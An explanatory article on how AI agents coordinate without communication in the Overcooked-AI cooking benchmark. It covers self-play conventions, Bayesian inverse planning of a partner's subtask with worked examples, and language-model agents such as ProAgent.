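# How language-model agents coordinate without messages in cooking tasks

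## The shared kitchen and the rule against messages

Overcooked-AI is a research version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which players work together in a kitchen and score by delivering dishes. It has two cooks in a small kitchen. They can see everything each other does but can't exchange messages, so each has to work out from the other's actions what the other is trying to do. In the early experiments, the cooks were people or small neural networks that had practised the game for millions of steps. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models such as GPT-4, which learned from text. The model reads a written description of the kitchen and answers with what to do next.

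We call the player whose reasoning is in question the agent, and the other player the partner. Coordination is difficult mostly because the agent does not know the partner's strategy.

### The rules

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced the game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* because they wanted a task in which coordination was hard but ordinary learning algorithms still worked. The kitchen is a grid of floor squares, counters, pots, onion dispensers, plate dispensers and a serving point. At every time step, both players simultaneously choose one of six primitive actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact. The effect of "interact" depends on the square the player is facing. The player can take an onion or a plate from a dispenser, or put down whatever it holds on an empty counter.

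A soup takes three onions. Once the third is in the pot, the soup cooks for 20 time steps, and then a player with a plate can lift it out and carry it to the serving point. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. An episode usually lasts 400 steps. The dispensers never run out, so the players are limited by time and floor space. According to the project page, HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked-AI*, the aim is for players to "split up tasks on the fly".

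*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) lists a baseline of about 199 points for two copies of a trained agent in the smallest kitchen, which is about ten soups, or one every forty steps. Scores from different versions of the game are not always comparable. In CoGrid's *Overcooked*, a later reimplementation, soup takes 30 steps to cook and players have a seventh action.

### Five kitchens

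A layout is one kitchen map. Carroll and colleagues drew five, and these became the standard set.

- Cramped Room has one pot and very little floor. The cooks get in each other's way, and most of the difficulty lies in moving about.
- In Asymmetric Advantages each cook has a separate half of the kitchen, and both can reach the same two pots. The onions are close by in one half and the serving point is close by in the other, so the cooks do best if each takes the jobs that are short from where it stands.
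- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop around a central counter, and the cooks have to travel between the bottom left and the top right. If they walk round in opposite directions they meet head-on. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024) points out how few choices this leaves: going left or right, and which objects to pass over the counter.
- Forced Coordination has a counter running through it. One cook can reach the onions and plates, the other can reach the pots and the serving point, and neither can finish a soup alone.
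- Counter Circuit is a longer loop. A cook can carry each onion all the way round to the pots, but it is quicker to put the onion on the central counter for the other cook to pick up. In one sample state from Agashe and colleagues that matches this kitchen, the agent stands at the dispenser holding an onion, six or seven steps from the pots, with a shared counter right beside it. Using the counter only pays if the partner takes the onion from the other side.

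In four of these kitchens, a cook can score with a partner who contributes nothing. When Carroll and colleagues trained agents from scratch alongside a competent model of human play, the agents never learned to cook well on most layouts and left the scoring to the human model. Forced Coordination was the exception, because both players have to work there before the team can score. In the other four kitchens, a team's score reflects both how well each cook works and how well the two coordinate.

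### One soup, two cooks

CoGrid has a map of Cramped Room in characters, where U is the pot, O an onion dispenser, = the plates, @ the serving point and C a counter:

```
CCUCC
O   O
C   C
C=C@C
```

There are six floor squares, and only the top middle one touches the pot.

In one example, the agent stands on the left and the partner on the right, each facing an onion dispenser, and the pot is empty. After each takes an onion, both need the same square, so the agent has to guess whether the partner is about to step into it. They waste the step if they both move and collide, or if they both wait. The agent could go first, drop its onion in the pot and step back to the left, after which the partner could add a second onion and step back to the right.

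The pot needs one more onion, and each cook is standing next to a dispenser. Each has to guess whether the other will fetch it. If both do, one is left holding an onion that won't fit in the pot, and if each leaves it to the other, cooking doesn't start.

When the agent adds the third onion, the soup starts to cook. Only one plate is needed, so one cook should get it while the other takes an onion for the next soup. The agent must again guess which job its partner will take, probably from the partner's first step or two. Guessing from what the partner ought to do can go wrong. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment in Asymmetric Advantages when a human cook is close to the plates and a finished soup, while the best joint plan is for the human to add an onion elsewhere and for the agent to deliver the soup. The human is visibly going for a plate, but an agent that assumes its partner plays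 perfectly expects the human to turn round, and keeps walking towards its own plate dispenser.

In Cramped Room, suppose the partner has the plate. When the soup is ready, the partner will need the square below the pot. If the agent is waiting there with the next onion, it has to judge when to move out of the way. The partner then has two routes for delivering the soup. It can go right, then down, and interact, or it can go down, then right, turn to face the serving point, and interact, which takes one more action. An agent in the top right corner blocks the shorter route. Either the agent moves or the partner takes the longer route, and neither knows which the other expects. Delivering the soup earns the team 20 points, and the sequence starts again.

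### The same problem in symbols

The kitchen is a multi-agent Markov decision process, a standard model of several players acting step by step. It has a set of states $S$ (where everyone and everything is), a set of actions for each player, and a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$, which gives the probability of the next state $s'$ when the agent does $a$ and the partner does $b$. There is a single reward $r_t$ at each step, and both players share it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the agent follows policy $\pi$ and the partner follows policy $\rho$, the expected score is

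$$J(\pi, \rho) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{400} r_t\Big].$$

The agent wants this to be as large as possible, but it controls only $\pi$. If it knew $\rho$, and if the partner responded only to the current state, the problem would shrink to a one-player game, because the partner would be just another part of the kitchen's machinery:

$$T_\rho(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \rho(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

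Carroll and colleagues do this when they train an agent with a fixed model of a human. When its partner is a stranger, the agent doesn't know $\rho$ and has at most 400 steps to learn about it.

When agents share a reward, a wrong guess about how a partner will act can lower the agent's own score. In a competitive game like chess, an opponent who plays worse than expected helps the agent. Carroll and colleagues give a toy example in which an agent plans for a perfect opponent, expects 3 points, and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent plans for a perfect partner and expects 8 points, but gets 1 when the human makes a mistake.

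### What silence leaves

The rule against messages means the players cannot send each other words or agreed signals. In tests with strangers, the two players also cannot practise together or decide beforehand who will fetch plates.

Each agent still has a full view of the kitchen. It can see where its partner stands, what the partner holds, what lies on the counters, how many onions each pot contains and whether the soup is ready. It cannot see what the partner intends or how the partner tends to play.

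Agents also see each other's actions, and some of these convey information. A partner that picks up a plate while soup is cooking reveals its next move, whether or not it means to. An agent can also choose an action partly because it is easy to interpret, which researchers in human-robot interaction call acting legibly. Such actions become necessary in kitchens that hide the recipe from one cook.

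Reading a partner in this way draws on theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and intentions to others and to predict their actions from them. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an everyday example: someone walks to the fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it, and an onlooker concludes that the person is hungry. The classic test for children concerns false beliefs. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. In the standard Overcooked kitchens, both cooks can always see the whole kitchen, so this kind of false belief doesn't arise. These kitchens mainly require cooks to infer each other's goals and intentions.

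Some cooking benchmarks, such as Collab-Overcooked, let language-model agents talk to each other. Outside cooking, *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests whether agents with no shared training can adapt to one another through ordinary language. An agent that can ask "are you getting the plate?" does not need to infer the answer, so a high score on these tests is poor evidence that it can coordinate without messages.

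The distinction can also be unclear in experiments without messages. Agashe and colleagues give their models a prompt with a slot for conventions that the players "have agreed to follow". They use the same prompt when the partner is a stranger who has not agreed to any conventions.

### Strangers

Researchers have two names for the problem of working with an unfamiliar partner, the older of which is ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues characterise it by three assumptions in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022): the players could not coordinate beforehand, the agent can change its teammates' behaviour only by acting within the task, and everyone shares an objective. Teammates may also have private aims, as long as these do not conflict with the shared one.

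Zero-shot coordination is narrower than ad hoc teamwork. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine several designers who build agents separately, knowing the agents will have to work together, and ask what learning method the designers should all adopt. The designers can agree on the method but not on the resulting strategy. In this strict form, an agent arrives with a finished policy and has no time to update it, whereas agents in ad hoc teamwork usually learn about their teammates during play.

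(Terminology note: papers on language-model agents use "zero-shot coordination" more loosely, for any play with a partner never met before, with no joint training and no prior communication. An agent that revises its view of the partner halfway through an episode counts under this usage. By Hu and colleagues' definition it would be closer to ad hoc teamwork.)

Two kinds of score go with these ideas. Self-play pairs an agent with a copy of itself. Cross-play pairs it with an agent developed separately. Since the two starting positions can differ, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two teams by swapping one member each way and averaging:

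$$XP = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(J(\pi_1^1, \pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1, \pi_1^2)\big),$$

where the subscript is the team and the superscript is the seat. A large drop from self-play to cross-play means that the agents rely on habits that only their training partners share.

Agents described as "developed separately" usually come from running the same code with different random seeds. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this makes the test too easy by pairing agents from different implementations of one method, Other-Play. They found almost no difference (4.89 within an implementation, 4.85 across them), though they used only one environment, which was unrelated to cooking. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes cross-play between agents trained by the same method from cross-play between agents trained by different methods.

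In the kitchen, the partners in tests are mostly of four types.

- Copies of the agent. For a language model this means the same model in both seats. The copies have never practised together, but they share whatever habits the model has.
- Population-trained agents, which have learned by reinforcement with many simulated partners. In the version described in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, the training partners come from runs with different random seeds, which settle arbitrary choices differently, and include half-trained versions, which stand in for less skilled players.
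- Human proxies, which are models trained to imitate recorded human play. Carroll and colleagues built theirs from about 16 recorded games per layout. The proxies do not learn during an episode, as people do, and in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they play markedly worse than in the other three kitchens.
- Agents with particular habits. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans* gives its simulated players hidden rewards of their own, on the grounds that people have preferences that the game's score does not capture.

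### Why practice with a copy fails

Hu and colleagues describe a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine and score the full point every time. Which one they settle on is an accident of training, so agents from separate runs will match about one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. With a stranger, the sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Agents trained by ordinary self-play would never pick it, because matching on it always scores less in training.

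A rule like "always the fourth lever" is a convention, an arbitrary choice that is useful only if both players follow it. Self-play produces conventions in kitchens too. In 2019 Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of three, and both kinds did very well with their training partners. When paired with the human proxy, they struggled even to match an agent that imitated people. An agent that had practised with a separate model of human play did much better.

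In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for a human to collect its soup while the human was busy filling the bottom pot. In Coordination Ring, the agents relied on everyone moving in one direction during each part of the job, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In Cramped Room, they kept trying to take the shorter delivery route even when a human was standing in the corner.

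Carroll and colleagues also ran the test with 60 real people, and the effect was weaker. The agent trained with a human model beat the other two in three layouts and roughly tied with the better of them in the remaining two. That analysis left out games in which people seemed to be provoking the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = .06). The effect may have been weaker partly because people learned the agent's odd habits and kept out of its way, which the proxy could not do.

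Later results give an idea of how much the kitchen matters. In *ProAgent*, a paper on an early language-model agent for this game, Zhang, Yang and colleagues paired a self-play agent with several other kinds of agent. The table compares their averages with the self-play baseline that Agashe and colleagues list. The comparison is rough because the agents come from different training runs.

| Layout | Self-play agent with a copy (Agashe and colleagues) | Self-play agent with other agents, from each starting position (Zhang and colleagues) |
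|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 198.8 | 168.5 and 172.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 190.8 | 122.0 and 133.3 |
| Forced Coordination | 151.9 | 6.7 and 30.2 |
| Counter Circuit | 122.3 | 64.7 and 60.7 |

In Cramped Room, the agent loses about a seventh of its score. In Forced Coordination, it averages a third of a soup per episode when it plays from one side.

### Why language models

Training an agent with more varied partners helps, but its performance then depends on how varied those partners were. It may also depend on the kitchen layout. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each layout, and *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* criticises the field's habit of testing agents in the kitchens where they trained.

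Agashe and colleagues give a language model the rules, a description of the kitchen and a list of available actions, but no training on the task and no worked examples. Zhang and colleagues hoped that the common sense such models absorb from text would let them infer what an unfamiliar teammate intends without being told. The models have never practised with copies of themselves, so they have had no chance to form the private conventions that cause problems for self-play agents. However, their training text may well have included material about the game, whose code has been public since 2019. The early scores were good enough to keep people interested in the approach.

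The model picks a skill, a task-level behaviour such as "pick up an onion" or "put the onion in the pot", and an ordinary program called the controller finds a path and turns the skill into primitive actions. Language models were bad at interpreting grids, so Agashe and colleagues use other software to compute the distances and give them to the model as text. The model reads, for example, that a pot is six steps away and that Bob, the partner, is blocking that pot. The text also lists what Bob is holding and how far he is from everything. It includes the agent's own past actions but not Bob's, so this particular agent has to guess what Bob is doing from where he stands and what he is holding.

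## Inferring a partner's subtask from its movements

A description of the current moment leaves out how the partner got there. A cook standing in the middle of the floor with empty hands could be going for an onion or a plate, and an observer can usually tell which from its last two steps. Inverse planning uses those steps to infer the cook's goal by working out which goal would make them sensible. This is the reverse of ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and works out what to do.

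Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, turned this idea into a cooking agent. Their algorithm, Bayesian Delegation, needs the rules of the kitchen, a recipe split into subtasks, and a planner that can find a good way to do each one. It uses no language model and no practice games. Every step is an explicit calculation, which makes the algorithm an unusually exact account of how to infer a partner's subtask. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, combined it with a language-model planner in an agent called BayesBeliefAgent.

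### From footsteps to a plan

At each time step, the agent lists the possible allocations, which are the ways to assign each player a subtask. If the available subtasks are fetching an onion and fetching a plate, two players have four possible allocations, because each player can take either subtask. Both can take the same one because some kitchens require players to share a subtask. For example, if only one player can reach the tomatoes and only the other can reach the knife, chopping a tomato takes both. The agent leaves out subtasks that nobody can start yet, such as plating a tomato that hasn't been chopped.

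The agent then works out how likely each observed action was under each allocation. Its planner supplies $Q_\tau(s, a)$, the expected future reward, counted towards finishing subtask $\tau$, of doing $a$ in state $s$ and playing well from then on. A rule called the softmax turns these values into probabilities, so that better actions are more probable:

$$P(a \mid s, \tau) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_\tau(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_\tau(s,a')}}.$$

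The number $\beta$ sets how competent the agent assumes the players are. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and at large $\beta$ the players almost always take the best one. Wang and colleagues used 1.3, with a penalty of 1 for each time step and a further 0.1 for moving. With those settings, a cook walking straight across open floor towards its goal steps forward with probability about 0.69, stays put with probability about 0.19, and goes in each of the other three directions with probability about 0.04. If the agent assumed a perfect partner, that last probability would be zero, so one stray step would rule out the partner's true subtask and no later evidence could bring it back.

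The agent multiplies these probabilities over the whole history $H$, multiplies the result by the prior, and normalises:

$$P(z \mid H) = \frac{P(z)\,\prod_t \prod_i P(a_{i,t} \mid s_t, z_i)}{\sum_{z'} P(z')\,\prod_t \prod_i P(a_{i,t} \mid s_t, z'_i)}.$$

Here $z$ is an allocation, $z_i$ is the subtask it gives to player $i$, and $a_{i,t}$ is what that player did at time $t$. Normalising means dividing by the total over all allocations, so the probabilities add up to one.

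The product covers the agent's own moves as well as its partner's. The agent ignores what it intended and judges its own moves as an observer would. Both agents therefore reason from the same evidence, and their beliefs tend to converge on the same allocation of subtasks.

The prior $P(z)$ favours allocations whose subtasks can be finished soon. Each subtask in an allocation adds a weight of one over the estimated number of steps left to finish it, so a subtask four steps from completion counts about twice as much as one eight steps away. Whenever any agent finishes a subtask or a new one becomes possible, the agent discards its beliefs and recomputes the prior.

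Finally, the agent picks the most probable allocation of subtasks and does its own part. If the two cooks have different subtasks, the agent predicts the partner's route by assuming that the partner treats everyone else as standing still, and plans its own best route around the predicted one. If they share a subtask, the agent works out a joint plan as if a single planner controlled both cooks, and performs its own half. Cooks that plan this way can discover that passing food over a counter helps.

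### A worked example

Suppose the partner is fetching either an onion or a plate, at even odds, and it takes a step towards the onions. Say that this step has probability 0.7 if it wants an onion and 0.2 if it wants a plate. Then

$$P(\text{onion}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.35}{0.45} \approx 0.78.$$

That becomes the starting point for the next step, and so on:

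| Partner's move | Probability if fetching an onion | Probability if fetching a plate | Belief in "onion" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.50 |
| Step towards the onions | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.78 |
| Another step towards the onions | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Step through a corridor both routes share | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.92 |
| Step back towards the plates | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| Another step back | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.20 |

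The corridor step changes nothing, because both hypotheses predicted it equally well. Evidence counts only to the extent that the hypotheses disagree about it.

The step back is strong evidence for a plate. On its own, it would cut the agent's belief in "onion" from 0.50 to about 0.13. After two steps towards the onions, it only lowers that belief to 0.64, so the agent still expects an onion until the partner takes a second step back. Each step towards the onions multiplies the odds on "onion" by 3.5, and each step back divides them by 7. After ten steps towards the onions, the partner would have to take seven steps back before the agent considered a plate more likely.

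This calculation is correct if the partner has a single subtask throughout, since one step that doesn't fit an otherwise direct walk is then probably a random deviation. But the formula doesn't account for a partner that switches subtasks. Bayesian Delegation partly avoids this problem by resetting its beliefs when the set of available subtasks changes, but a partner switching partway through a subtask doesn't trigger a reset.

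### How well it cooks

Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simplified game with tomatoes, lettuces, knives and plates but no pots. They used three kitchens that differ only in whether a central counter leaves the floor open, narrows it to a bottleneck, or cuts it in two. In each kitchen the cooks made a plate of chopped tomato, separate plates of tomato and lettuce, or a mixed salad. They ran each of the nine combinations 20 times, with a limit of 100 time steps per run.

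Each of the four baseline agents lacks a feature of Bayesian Delegation. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better.

| Agent | What it lacks | Steps with a copy of itself | Steps with the other agent types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | | 35.3 | 48.3 |
| Uniform Priors | Starts with all allocations equally likely | 50.4 | 48.8 |
| Fixed Beliefs | Never updates on what players do | 37.6 | 50.0 |
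| Divide and Conquer | Cannot share a subtask | 71.6 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | Ignores what others are doing | 71.1 | 63.4 |

The Fixed Beliefs agent does no inference from movements, yet when paired with a copy of itself it needs only 2.3 more steps than the full algorithm. Removing the sensible prior adds about 15 steps. With that prior, two copies both start by assuming that each will do whatever is quickest, which is usually right. With unfamiliar partners, the full algorithm beats Fixed Beliefs by 1.7 steps, about one and a half standard errors. So in these kitchens most of the score comes from a good initial guess and the ability to share a subtask. Divide and Conquer and Greedy almost never finish with a copy of themselves when the counter cuts the kitchen in two.

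Inferring a partner's subtask matters more when the cooks have more to disagree about. With three cooks, Bayesian Delegation takes 34.5 steps and Fixed Beliefs takes 41.3. With two cooks, Bayesian Delegation also makes fewer "shuffles", moves that undo the previous move (about 1.0, compared with 2.6 for Fixed Beliefs). The mixed salad is hard to coordinate because the cooks can assemble it in three orders and need to settle on the same one. Agents that don't learn often got stuck with one holding the plate and the other holding the lettuce, and neither could finish until one of them put something down.

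Inference without joint planning can even hurt performance. In a shorter paper of the same year, also titled *Too Many Cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed the agents' ability to plan jointly but kept the inference. On one recipe, these agents ran out of time because each stood aside, expecting the other to come through. In some cases, agents that made no inferences did as well or better.

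The main paper also compares the algorithm's inferences with people's. Forty-five participants watched six short scenes of two cooks at work and made 51 judgements each, rating how likely each allocation was as the scene went on. Bayesian Delegation's probabilities had a correlation of 0.78 with the average human ratings. The correlation was 0.69 for both Uniform Priors and Fixed Beliefs, 0.56 for Divide and Conquer and 0.17 for Greedy. In one ambiguous scene, a cook carries a tomato to a counter, either to plate it or to free its hands for the lettuce. After a few steps, the algorithm raises the probability that the cook is plating the tomato.

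This is decent evidence that people use both the prior and the updates. But Wang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ to the same judgements, and the participants were watching the cooks, which is easier than cooking with them.

### Choosing from a library of partners

The hypotheses don't have to be subtasks. They can be whole types of partner. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2023), in *Making Friends in the Dark*, gave an agent a library of models, each describing a task together with a particular partner's way of doing it. For each model $m_k$ the agent has already computed a good policy $\hat\pi_k$. During play it updates its probabilities $p_t(m_k)$ with Bayes' rule and mixes the policies accordingly:

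$$\pi_t(a) = \sum_k p_t(m_k)\, \hat\pi_k(a).$$

The agent never observes its partner's actions and normally observes only part of its surroundings, so the ATPO algorithm scores each model by how well that model predicts the agent's next observation. ATPO was compared with BOPA, an earlier method of the same kind that has access to the full state.

One of ATPO's eleven test domains was a small Overcooked kitchen. The agent played a helper that put onions and plates on a counter for a cook, and each episode ended after one soup or 50 steps. The cook was one of four types. One played optimally, one acted at random, and two played optimally except that one collected ingredients only from the upper end of the counter and the other only from the lower end. Unlike in ATPO's usual setting, the helper could see the whole kitchen.

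A helper that knew the cook's type in advance averaged 39.0 points. ATPO and BOPA, which had to infer it, averaged 25.3 and 24.8. A control agent that picked a type from the library at random at every step averaged 27.9, so inferring the cook's type brought no measurable benefit. However, the test was weak. Each average comes from 32 trials that mostly ended either in a soup or in a score near −50, so its standard error is more than 10 points.

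Identifying a partner's type helps only if it changes what the agent does, and the same algorithm did much better where the hypotheses required different behaviour. In an open grid where the agent had to work out which squares the team was trying to reach, ATPO scored 86.5 and the random picker 39.9. Ribeiro and colleagues interpret a small gap between the two as a sign that the models in the library are alike.

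Across all the domains, the correct model became the most likely one after about 5 steps on average and reached a probability of around 90% after 20. Twenty steps is a twentieth of a standard Overcooked episode, but a cook fetches an ingredient or two in roughly that time.

### Inferring in layers

Planning for every hypothesis takes a lot of computation. In *Resonating Minds*, Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp (2021) reran the Bayesian Delegation code and found that each agent took about 28 seconds to choose an action. Their own model, HAICA (hierarchical active inference for collaborative agents), took about 0.01 seconds.

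HAICA keeps beliefs in two layers. The upper layer holds goals, which are the ordered soups a cook could be working on. The lower layer holds about a dozen intentions, such as picking up an onion, using the pot or handing something over. A partner's action is evidence about both. If the partner picks up a tomato, it intends to use a tomato, which makes tomato soup the more likely goal.

In HAICA, the agent estimates the likelihood of a partner's action under a given intention by computing what it would do itself in the partner's position. If the partner does exactly that, the agent assigns the action a probability of 0.9. This takes much less computation than the softmax, which compares the value of every action, but it relies on the partner being similar to the agent.

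The agent then lets its beliefs about the partner pull on its beliefs about what it should do itself, which Pöppel and colleagues call belief resonance. If $P$ is the agent's own distribution over intentions and $Q$ is the distribution it has inferred for the partner, the new one is

$$P' = P + K(Q - P),$$

where $K$, between 0 and 1, is the agent's susceptibility. It then checks the result against what it can actually do from where it stands.

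This moves the agent's intention towards its partner's, whereas cooks usually do better by taking complementary jobs. It therefore hardly helped when both cooks could see the orders. In the layout like Asymmetric Advantages, the best settings raised the score from 268.5 to 270.5. It helped a lot when only one cook could see the orders, because the other could infer from its partner which soup to make. The team then recovered most of its lost score in every layout except the one like Forced Coordination. When both cooks were highly susceptible, each tried to follow the other and the team did badly.

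Pöppel and colleagues also deal with the slow recognition of change. They point out that after many small likelihoods a hypothesis can get so close to zero that new evidence barely moves it. Their remedy is to pass the beliefs through another softmax after each update,

$$P'(i) \propto e^{\beta (P(i) + \mu)},$$

with $\beta = 2$ and $\mu = 0.1$. (As the formula is written, $\mu$ cancels out when the probabilities are normalised, so $\beta$ does the work.) This keeps every hypothesis alive. In the onion-and-plate example, belief in "onion" would be 0.84 after two steps towards the onions instead of 0.92, and a single step back would bring it down to 0.43 instead of 0.64. The agent would notice the change one step sooner.

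The drawback is that no belief can exceed 0.88 with two hypotheses, or about 0.40 with a dozen.

In the nine combinations from *Too many cooks*, HAICA finished 89% of episodes in an average of 60.8 steps, and Bayesian Delegation finished 92% in 36.5. HAICA's results are somewhat inflated because they use the best pair of susceptibilities for each combination, chosen after trying every pair. HAICA took just over a second of computing time per episode, and Bayesian Delegation took about 35 minutes. With a reduced planner, Bayesian Delegation took 67 seconds per episode and still finished 86% in 51.0 steps, so the full planner produced only a modest improvement for much of its extra computing time.

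### What silence costs

All these methods have to wait for the partner to do something informative. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) measured how much a short instruction adds to the evidence from movements. They showed people animations of a human and a robot collecting one of four coloured gems in a maze of locked doors, and asked at several points which gem the pair were trying to reach. Half of the 120 participants also read an instruction that the human gave the robot at the start, such as a request to unlock the blue door.

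Before anyone moved, participants who saw an instruction put an average probability of 0.51 on the right gem. Those who didn't put 0.23 on it, about what they would get by guessing among four. The averages were 0.56 and 0.44, respectively, at the middle judgement, and 0.94 and 0.92 at the last. Participants who saw an instruction also agreed more with one another. An inverse-planning model, which used GPT-3 to estimate how likely each instruction was under each plan, showed the same pattern.

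Without messages, agents took longer to infer their partner's subtask, but their final inferences differed little. The delay causes problems in a kitchen because an agent that isn't certain its partner is fetching the plate until the partner picks it up may already have walked most of the way to the plates itself.

The delay in inferring a partner's goal depends on how much the possible goals have in common. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, simulated a human and a robot taking turns to cook one of 30 dishes, where only the human knew which. Many of the dishes begin the same way, with water, salt or a tomato. These shared steps do little to identify the dish, and an adapted version of Bayesian Delegation kept assigning probability to several recipes. Teams using it needed 11.0 more steps than the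 18.7 that the average recipe requires. Teams whose robot steered the human towards choices that revealed the dish needed only 0.7 more than that average. The algorithm was adapted considerably, with turn-taking and a search only two moves deep, so the result is better evidence about the effect of overlapping recipes than about how the original algorithm would have performed.

### What the method takes for granted

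Someone has to list the hypotheses in advance. Bayesian Delegation gets its list from a formal description of the recipe, ATPO from its library, and Ghose and colleagues from a fixed menu of dishes. Bayes' rule compares the listed hypotheses only with one another. Suppose the partner does something that has probability 0.02 under "onion" and 0.002 under "plate". That action is unlikely under both hypotheses, so the partner is probably doing something else, such as getting out of the way. But an agent that started from even odds would now be 91% sure that the partner wants an onion. A longer list reduces this risk, but each added subtask requires more planning and means that more actions fit several hypotheses at once.

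The other assumption is that the partner is roughly rational by the agent's own standard. The softmax allows for random slips but not systematic ones, such as a cook's habit of always taking a longer route. Ying and colleagues noticed that their model's inferences could go wrong when the human stood idle for a few extra steps, and they add that real people may prefer to move less and leave more of the work to the robot. The self-play agents that always went round Coordination Ring in one direction would also lead to wrong inferences. If one of them set off the long way round to a plate just behind it, an inverse planner would conclude that it wanted something else.

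## Asking a language model what the partner intends

ProAgent, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2023, uses a language model to infer what the partner intends, whereas an inverse planner calculates how well each subtask explains the partner's steps. ProAgent describes the kitchen in words, prompts the model for what the agent should do (and, in one version, what the partner will do), and acts on the answer. Later agents for this game often extend ProAgent or use it as a baseline.

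### Turning the kitchen into text

The game stores the kitchen as a grid of symbols. Zhang and colleagues first gave the grid directly to GPT-3.5, but it could not work out the distances between symbols. They also gave a picture of the kitchen to MiniGPT-4, a model that accepts images, but it planned badly. ProAgent therefore uses ordinary code to write a short description of the kitchen. One description, from Cramped Room, lists the coordinates of the dispensers, pot and serving point, what each player is holding (one onion) and what is in the pot (nothing).

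Unlike Agashe and colleagues' text, ProAgent's sample descriptions don't give either player's position or distance from anything, and the instructions tell the model not to use location information. This removes most of the evidence that inverse planning relies on. The description of an empty-handed partner is the same whether the partner has just taken two steps towards the onions or two steps towards the plates. The model has to predict the partner's intention from what the partner holds and what the kitchen needs.

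Before the description, the model receives a fixed text that Zhang and colleagues call the knowledge library. It contains the rules of the game, the available skills with their preconditions, and some worked examples. It also states that the two players cannot communicate and that the partner follows "a certain strategy", without specifying which.

### One decision

The model replies in a set format. In the fullest version of the prompt, it writes an analysis of the scene, then the partner's intention, then a plan for the agent. It has to choose both the intention and the plan from the same six options: pick up an onion, put an onion in the pot, pick up a plate, fill the plate with soup, deliver the soup, or put something on a counter.

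One worked example has two pots, one empty and one with a single onion. The agent holds an onion and the partner holds nothing. According to the analysis, neither pot is full, so the agent should add its onion and the partner should fetch one. The partner's stated intention is therefore "pick up an onion", and the agent's plan is "put the onion in the pot".

This reasoning derives the partner's intention from what a sensible cook ought to do. The only evidence it uses about the partner is that the partner's hands are empty. An agent that reasoned this way would misjudge the human described by Carroll and colleagues, who was heading for a plate when the best joint plan was to add an onion.

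The six options also leave out waiting and stepping aside, so the model has to describe a partner that is making room as doing something else. (The instructions are not quite consistent here. One part tells the agent it cannot wait, and another defines a skill for waiting up to 20 time steps.)

Next, a verifier checks whether the agent can carry out the chosen skill. To pick up a plate, for example, the agent needs empty hands and there must be soup cooking or ready. If the check fails, ProAgent asks the model to go through the preconditions one by one and find the one that isn't met. It then adds the model's explanation to the prompt and asks for a new plan.

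The model can also get this wrong. In one sample, the agent is holding a plate and has chosen to pick up an onion. The model first outputs that the agent's hand is empty, and corrects the error only when ProAgent prompts it to double-check. Zhang and colleagues found that one round of checking was usually enough.

The verifier tests only whether a skill is possible. Suppose the pot needs one more onion, the agent's hands are empty, and the partner is already carrying an onion to the pot. "Pick up an onion" passes the check, even though the partner is about to fill the pot.

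Once a skill passes, the controller carries it out. In a logged example where the plan is to fill a plate with soup, the agent turns to face the pot at time step 38, interacts with it at step 39, and has the soup at step 40. A single reply from the model covers all three steps.

The controller also looks for another route when the partner blocks the way, and it moves the agent at random when the model provides no clear goal. Zhang and colleagues credit the random moves with breaking deadlocks caused by trained partners' conventions. So some of the agent's apparent adaptation to its partner comes from ordinary code that doesn't model the partner.

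### Belief revision

ProAgent's memory stores each description together with the model's analysis, its prediction about the partner and the skill it chose. It can then set the prediction beside what the partner actually did, which Zhang and colleagues call belief revision. Their overview of the system includes this case, in which Alice is the agent and Bob is the partner:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
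| State description | Alice and Bob both have empty hands. The pot is empty. |
| Predicted intention for Bob | Pick up a plate |
| Plan for Alice | Pick up an onion |
| What Bob did | Picked up an onion |

The prediction is odd because, under the rules in the prompt, players should not fetch a plate unless soup is cooking or ready. It did no harm here, since Alice's plan was reasonable whatever Bob did.

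The first version of the paper, from August 2023, describes two ways to correct a wrong prediction. ProAgent can overwrite the prediction with what Bob did, or keep it and mark it as wrong so that the model can reason about the mistake. In the published version, ProAgent stores both the predictions and the actual behaviour and adds them to the next prompt.

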